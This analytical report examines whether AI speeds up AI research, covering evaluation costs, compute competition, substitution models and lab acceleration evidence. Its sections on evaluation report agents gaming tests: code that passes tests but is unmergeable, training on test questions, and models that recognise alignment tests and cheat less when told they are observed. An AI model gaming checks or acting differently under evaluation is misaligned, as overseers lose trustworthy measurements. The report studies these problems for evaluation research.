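Developers run these tests many times. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites Pythia, a family of 16 research models whose makers released 154 saved copies of each. Testing every copy of a small model can cost more than pretraining it. The article also collects prices for public benchmarks and estimates of how much evaluators can shorten each kind without changing its model rankings.

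| What the test involves | Example | Cost of one run | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering fixed questions | HELM, a broad set of language tests | $85 to $10,926 (in 2022) | 100x to 200x |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | GAIA, tasks for a general assistant | $8 to $2,829 | 2x to 3.5x |
| Training models | MLE-Bench, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Almost none |

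Benchmarks made of fixed questions are easy to shorten because a few questions often distinguish models as well as thousands do. Agent tasks are harder to shorten because each one is a single long attempt, and evaluators can't skip the middle. The hardest tests to shorten include those that measure AI research. One run of PostTrainBench, for instance, can use 280 chip-hours, and it can take ten hours even with a chip for every task.

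A single run is also weak evidence. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it must succeed on all eight runs. Testing nine models once on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000.

A company that spends $50 million or more on training a model can afford that, so time and reliability probably matter more to it than price. Limiting compute can also distort the result. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that tests with a fixed compute budget can systematically understate agents' abilities.

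### Checks before release

The final checks take longer and rely more on people. In September 2026, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after ten business days of access, during which it used five tasks. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview.

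A two-week check is a small part of a yearly release cycle, but it would take a fifth of the 69 days between METR's published summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 if all other work had to stop. In practice, evaluation can overlap with other work. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and had written down its observations by 23 September, 47 days before it published them.

Some evaluations would have been inconclusive even with more time. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

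Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough capability testing costs millions of dollars a year. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so a company could save money by waiting to test. But by then, many people would have cheap access to the abilities being tested.

### What AI already speeds up

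AI has made grading cheap. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 research papers, has 8,316 grading criteria. According to Hugging Face, a small AI model can grade one attempt at each paper for a total of $1,320. That is about 16 cents per criterion, or $66 per paper, while the agent's attempt costs about $400 per paper. Grading with o1, a more expensive model, would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt.

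Companies also automate part of the search for bad behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that agents carry out the audits. Better models help people check the tests too. OpenAI found that flaws in coding benchmarks have recently become easier to detect.

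Designing a good test is harder to automate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure. For this work, METR asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change soon, as newer models such as Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

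None of these figures measures how much time AI saves evaluators, and cheap grading helps only if the grades are right.

### Code that passes its tests

METR (March 2026) compared human judgement with the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The grader runs a set of software tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They judged that about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

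That figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. When METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 per cent, so METR counted an agent with a 34 per cent approval rate as reaching 50 per cent of the human standard. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

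The grader's rejections were usually correct. Maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. Passing the tests, however, was a poor sign that code was finished. Some of the code that passed was badly written or broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem at all.

METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to comments. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

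Still, the gap is large enough to cancel a substantial speedup. Suppose an agent doubles the number of test-passing changes a team produces each week, but maintainers approve them half as often as human-written changes. The team has no more usable code than before, and the reviewers have twice as much to read.

### When faster experiments produce more false results

Noise can have a similar effect in model training. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to a training recipe, and 20 of them help. A quick test catches 80 per cent of the useful changes but also passes 5 per cent of the useless ones. The agents keep 65 changes, of which 49 are useless. If AI speeds up the experiments tenfold, the agents keep ten times as many changes, and three quarters of them are still useless.

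About 15 of the 65 changes would pass a second, independent test with the same accuracy, and 13 of those help. Retesting only the apparent successes is therefore a good use of compute, and METR used this method to find that two models' speedrun gains were not real.

Repeating a test removes only random error, though. If an agent has trained on the test questions, as some did in PostTrainBench, rerunning the test gives another inflated score. Someone has to inspect the agent's work or write a new test, and both take longer.

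### Models that recognise tests

Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, have become harder to trust as models have improved. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the giveaway is that the setting looks fake or that the task is a honeypot, a trap designed to elicit misbehavior.

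Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its score, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

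A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern. In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. That line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. It barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

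Anthropic also looks for test awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can simply correct the audit score for test awareness.

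Progress in the other stages can therefore create more work for evaluators, who may need more realistic test environments, more evidence from real use and separate tests of evaluation awareness. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also tested whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

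### How much of a gain survives, and how soon it returns

Poor evaluation can waste a research gain, and slow evaluation can delay it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes both effects in a mathematical model. It follows a small extra gain in AI's research ability and asks whether the gain grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. The answer depends on three quantities:

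- a, how strongly better research ability would raise research productivity if nothing were lost along the way
- χ, the share of that effect that survives evaluation, integration and the rest of the development process
- σ, how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises

They combine into a single ratio:

R = χa/σ

The extra gain grows over successive cycles if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. If a is three times σ and half of the effect survives, R is 1.5. If worse evaluation then cuts the surviving share to 30 per cent, R falls to 0.9 and the extra gain fades, however quickly the laboratory works.

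The delay before a gain returns in a new model, τ, doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the gain can grow. If v is the current speed of progress, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ + vσ = vχa × e^(−λτ)

Dividing both sides by vσ gives 1 + λ/(vσ) = R × e^(−λτ). When research is very fast, λ/(vσ) is close to zero, so the equation reduces to

λ = ln(R)/τ

With R at 1.5, the extra gain becomes 1.5 times as large in each cycle. A six-month delay allows two cycles a year, so the extra gain grows 2.25-fold a year, a growth rate of about 0.81. A three-month delay allows four cycles, so it grows about 5.1-fold, a growth rate of 1.62.

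These rates are upper limits. At lower research speeds, the delay matters less:

| Research speed times difficulty (vσ, per year) | Growth rate with a six-month delay | Growth rate with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| No limit | 0.81 | 1.62 |

In the top row, halving the delay raises the growth rate by only a quarter. Faster evaluation therefore becomes more valuable as the rest of the research speeds up.

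In the model, rushing evaluation can also slow growth by lowering the surviving share. In the fast limit, if that share starts at 50 per cent, halving a six-month delay is worthwhile only if the share stays above 41 per cent. Evaluation usually accounts for only part of the delay, so rushing it gains less. Removing a two-week check from a six-month cycle would raise the growth rate from 0.81 to about 0.88, but a fall in the surviving share from 50 to about 48 per cent would cancel the gain.

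All of this is theory that hasn't been fitted to data. Burtsev assumes the six-month delay and notes that existing evidence doesn't separately identify a, χ or σ. The growth rate describes a small extra gain, not AI capability as a whole. METR's finding about code can't serve as an estimate of χ, because people can repair a rejected change and a merged one may add nothing to the next model. χ may also vary. Burtsev notes that human review and other bottlenecks can tighten as the volume of research rises, in which case a speedup in pretraining or post-training could itself reduce the share of gains that survives.

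## Do the stages compete for the same compute and human judgement?

Two speedups can interfere even when the techniques behind them work perfectly together, because every stage draws on the same pool of chips. Suppose a pretraining team and a post-training team each run 10 trial models a week, and every trial takes the same amount of compute. AI agents then halve the time that researchers need to prepare a trial, so each team could run 20. The number they actually run depends on the chips:

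| Trials the chips can support each week | Total if one team gets faster | Total if both teams get faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 |

With enough chips for only 30 trials, either speedup alone has its full effect and raises the total number of trials by half. Adding the second speedup doesn't raise the total further, though with enough chips the two together would double it. The shortage lowers the interaction ratio from 0.89 to 0.67, and each team gets 15 trials instead of the 20 it could use. With enough chips for only 20 trials, a faster team can run more trials only by taking chips from the other. A benchmark that gives every agent its own chips, as PostTrainBench does, would not measure this competition.

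### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take a minority of research and development (R&D) compute at every developer with usable figures:

| Developer | R&D compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 models | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

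The OpenAI figure is an estimate based on press reports. According to The Information and The New York Times, investor documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest values give $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

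*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The Olmo 3 figure comes from direct measurement. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82 per cent of the chip-hours, excluding the generation of training data on a separate supercomputer. For every chip-hour of final training, the team used about 2.2 chip-hours on development in pretraining and 10 to 13 in reinforcement learning.

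Development took about half of the compute for earlier models, when the work focused on pretraining, and a larger share for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the added stages, each of which has its own settings and data to test. A pretraining-only project has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

The division of compute between final training runs and experiments affects how much a pretraining improvement can free for other work. If final runs use 10 per cent of a developer's compute, halving what they need frees only 5 per cent of the total. An improvement that also halves the compute needed for every experiment could free up to half of the total.

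Coding agents also use research compute. OpenAI's July 2026 model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute used to run models for the company's own coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have grown from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and the second would leave far less compute for experiments. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures like this one don't measure research progress on their own.

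The compute available to a company is close to fixed over a few weeks, but over a few years the company can buy more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That covers more than research, since Epoch AI puts the company's projected R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents multiply the demand for experiments faster than a company can add chips, the teams will still have to compete for compute.

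### Can labour replace compute?

Researchers with more time can plan better experiments and learn more from each one, which may partly make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. Kwa used the same measure for different kinds of work. Here, σ is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0, they keep the same ratio of compute to researchers whatever the prices.

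In their model, research effort depends on experiment compute, K, and labour, L:

effort = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. Suppose K, L and effort all start at 1, and the weights are equal. If AI then increases labour while compute stays fixed, effort rises to these levels:

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
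| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output, however much labour is added. A single team can get past this limit by borrowing chips from other teams, but the whole laboratory can't. Speeding up one stage at a time could therefore look much more productive than speeding up all of them together.

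Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They combined estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, then fitted two versions of the model.

The first version counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

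The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Labour's share of spending also fell. If the relevant price is that of compute, companies bought so much more compute as it got cheaper that it took up a larger part of their budgets, which suggests that it was replacing labour. If the relevant price is that of an experiment, the fall in labour's share suggests that labour was a poor replacement, because companies kept paying for more expensive experiments instead of switching to labour.

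We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is the input that the second version studies. For the Olmo models, the ratio of development to final training rose from about 1 to 4.6 between two generations. If the ratio at the four companies changed nearly as much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

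The first estimate is fragile too. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it across the threshold, from 2.58 to 0.89. Controlling for training compute also reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

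### Smaller and cheaper experiments

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that fixed compute might not stop rapid progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Laboratories could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

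The first argument works if useful experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed to match today's best model. The laboratory can then run twice as many experiments at today's level. But if it uses the gain to train a stronger model, and useful experiments must use at least a hundredth of that model's compute, each experiment needs as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu's second version builds in this assumption, so better algorithms never increase the number of near-frontier experiments. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem, writing that if the best model were a future GPT-12, experiments on models the size of GPT-3 might not be very informative.

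Extrapolating from small experiments gives a large gain, but perhaps only once. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't change σ, so the gains from adding labour still eventually reach a ceiling. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to keep raising that ceiling.

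Small experiments can also make ideas look better or worse than they would at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2, though it became very important for later models. Epoch AI suggests that data improvements may suffer less from this problem, though their benefits could depend on scale too.

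Eth and Davidson also expect a laboratory short of compute to shift towards fine-tuning, prompting and other methods that need few large experiments. This would ease the competition, but newer forms of post-training use much more compute. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary assistant version. The final runs still took only about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with more than a million for pretraining, so experimenting with post-training still takes less compute.

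After allowing for fixed compute, Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles roughly 0.5 to 2 times each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this return to software research is above 1, and their range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

### What researchers expect

Researchers who run these experiments disagree almost as widely. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked them to imagine that a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. The table gives their estimates of the speedup from this 900-fold increase in labour and from three of its effects:

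| Researcher | Overall progress | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments | Better division of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x to 3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 3.3x | Below 1.5x to 2x | Above 1.5x to 2x | About 1.5x to 2x |
| 3 | 20x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 2.5x to 10x | 2x to 5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 3x to 10x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x |

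Most of them said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2x to 20x. In Whitfill and Wu's model with equal weights, that range corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 to 0.93, so compute would set a fairly high ceiling. With less weight on labour, the upper estimates would fit a σ above 1.

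Multiplying the separate estimates doesn't reliably give the overall estimate either. Researcher 3's three effects in the table would give at least 200x if they multiplied, yet the same person expected overall progress to be only 20x faster. Researcher 5's three effects multiply to less than 1.5x, which is below the overall speedup that researcher expected. The interviewers didn't ask how the effects combine, and the sample is tiny. But the researchers have direct experience of the work, and they still disagreed about whether better use of the chips would matter a little or a lot.

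### Judgement as a shared limit

When both teams in the opening example get faster, they send twice as many proposals to the people who decide which experiments get chips. If those people can properly study only 20 proposals a week, they must either give each one half as much attention or let the rest wait. Each team could use its speedup more easily if the other hadn't also sped up, because its proposals would compete with fewer others.

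Better judgement would help every stage at once. Suppose 2 of the 20 weekly trials normally lead to an improvement. If better choices raise that to 4, the laboratory finds improvements twice as fast with the same chips. Faster preparation alone, by contrast, achieves nothing in the row of the first table with room for only 20 trials.

The interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case finding more of them would matter a great deal. A third expected substantial speedups once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

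AI has since improved at some of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much time or compute the better decisions would save. Cunningham and colleagues also cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both how AI chose ideas and how it executed them. The post-training agents that kept to their first plan even when asked to reconsider had a similar weakness.

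If models make more of these decisions, human judgement will be less of a limit, but the longer models think about each choice, the more inference compute they will use. Choosing experiments would then compete with running them for the same chips, and a laboratory would have to decide how much compute to use for each.

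## Do whole laboratories show the gains combining?

A laboratory's overall rate of progress reflects every interaction between its stages, such as shared chips and slow evaluation. If AI has sped up several stages and the gains combine, models should be improving faster than they used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released relevant figures, but the figures conflict.

### What researchers produce

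People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues write that technical workers in METR's early 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of about 4x in March, and the company repeated that figure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra writes that by November, staff were informally reporting gains of about 12x from internal models.

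These estimates could be badly wrong. Kwa points to a METR trial from early 2025 in which open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) gave the results little weight because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. The AI safety group Redwood Research also has doubts about the 4x figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the group asks Anthropic to say precisely what speedup it believes in, and would prefer an outside party to run the surveys.

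Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa thinks wordier code probably explains little of the later rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models are not much wordier.

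Kwa's argument that this implies a gain of more than 2x per researcher depends heavily on β, the share of time that coding used to take. With an elasticity of substitution of 1,

gain per researcher = 8^β

Kwa assumes a share of 50 per cent, which gives 2.83x. A share of 30 per cent would give 1.9x, and 70 per cent would give 4.3x. The formula also leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. If AI made all that other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

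None of these figures includes compute, the other main input to research. Kwa uses a rough rule from researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the research speedup equals the labour speedup to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. The table applies this rule with compute held fixed.

| Source of the labour estimate | Speedup of labour | Implied speedup of research |
|---|---|---|
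| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | 1.2x to 1.5x |
| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| Anthropic's poll in March | 4x | 2.1x |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff in November | 12x | 3.9x |

By this rule, labour must become about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast. That could explain why Anthropic said in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even though its researchers reported a fourfold gain.

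### Anthropic's models

By August, Anthropic's position had shifted. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

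According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

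METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Independent readers have proposed other explanations for the public data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Such a jump might come from a larger model and need not happen again. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no change in pace.

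The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores went through a similar change in late 2025. If AI research agents had added another speedup to the one from reasoning models, one might expect a company's scores to have sped up twice, to about four times the original pace. Instead, each company's scores sped up once. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

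The cause matters to whether the speedups combine, because an acceleration from reinforcement learning would reflect a stage that had become more important, with or without help from AI agents. METR saw far more evidence than its critics and still favours AI as the main cause, so its view deserves a lot of weight. But judged only on the public scores, nostalgebraist's explanation fits about as well.

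### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published figures for a single stage. They give the loss of the base models behind 13 releases since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

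The change is even sharper when converted into effective compute. Suppose loss follows the kind of curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, with a floor E that no amount of compute can remove. Then

annual fall in loss = α × (loss − E) × growth rate of effective compute

As loss approaches the floor, the same growth in compute reduces it by less. If α and E haven't changed, the growth rate must therefore have risen by more than a factor of 7.1. The rate is logarithmic, so multiplying it by 7.1 raises the annual growth factor to the power of 7.1. If effective compute for OpenAI's base models had previously doubled every year, it would now be growing about 137-fold a year, or more than 2,000-fold if it had previously tripled.

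Growth like that could hardly continue for long, which suggests that some of the change is catch-up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers one such explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving together. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied that backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that others have to improve on.

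A backlog of delayed research would explain the sevenfold ratio, since the delay would have made the old slope shallow and the new one steep, but a backlog eventually runs out. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower loss by 0.044, which the new rate achieves in less than four months. The true backlog may be several times larger, because the old rate was unusually slow, but if loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, delayed research will become a poor explanation. AI may also have helped clear the backlog. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, which would include improvements made by agents.

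The most interesting evidence on how gains combine is that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but its finished models' scores on the ECI and on METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December on this gap.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If further cuts in loss raised the score at the same rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. METR measured a pace of about 29 points a year at Anthropic, the faster-moving company on nostalgebraist's reading. The 56-point estimate is rough because it rests on one pair of models, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that much of the pretraining gain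 either has not reached the finished models yet or does not show up in these scores.

METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, and its benchmark score depends partly on how much those steps help. If the new base models predict much better but gain less from thinking at length, their scores will rise more slowly than expected from their loss. The pretraining speedup would then be real, but post-training would not yet make full use of it. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

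Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Anthropic's curve also falls over time, but the two were measured on different test data, so their slopes are hard to compare. Anthropic has also seen the opposite mismatch, in the three Sonnet models that improved with no change in loss.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

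About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12 per cent used to take 12 per cent of engineers' time, automating them completely would make coding only 1.14 times as fast. AI presumably speeds up the remaining changes too, but people would still limit the pace. Anthropic also reports that AI writes most of its code, so the share of code that AI writes is evidently a poor guide to how fast a laboratory's models improve.

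In an interview a month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). By this he meant AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements may be compatible. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it. The index's steady rise is evidence against speedups across the stages having already combined into a large acceleration there, but it doesn't prove that AI contributes little. The later remarks could also describe gains that came after the October figures.

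### Capabilities and discoveries outside the laboratories

Progress on public benchmarks began to accelerate before agents could do much research. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures: the ECI, the length of software task that models can complete half the time, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). Progress on the first three had sped up. For each of these, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted each measure individually almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

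WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result fits the idea that one stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, produced most of the acceleration, because a general speedup of research should have sped up progress on WeirdML too.

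If AI were speeding up all kinds of technical research, the rate of public discoveries should have changed. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this change and found that results varied widely between fields.

| Field | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | From 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026 |
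| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | From 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July |
| Optimisation of algorithms | Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year, with no acceleration |

The optimisation data are the most relevant to training AI. METR collected seven long histories of progress, including those of the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, a commercial solver for planning problems and the theoretical limit on how quickly computers can multiply matrices. Agents had set records in both training contests, and a system from the company Hiverge cut the best time in the image contest by about 23 per cent. But none of the seven histories showed a clear change of slope.

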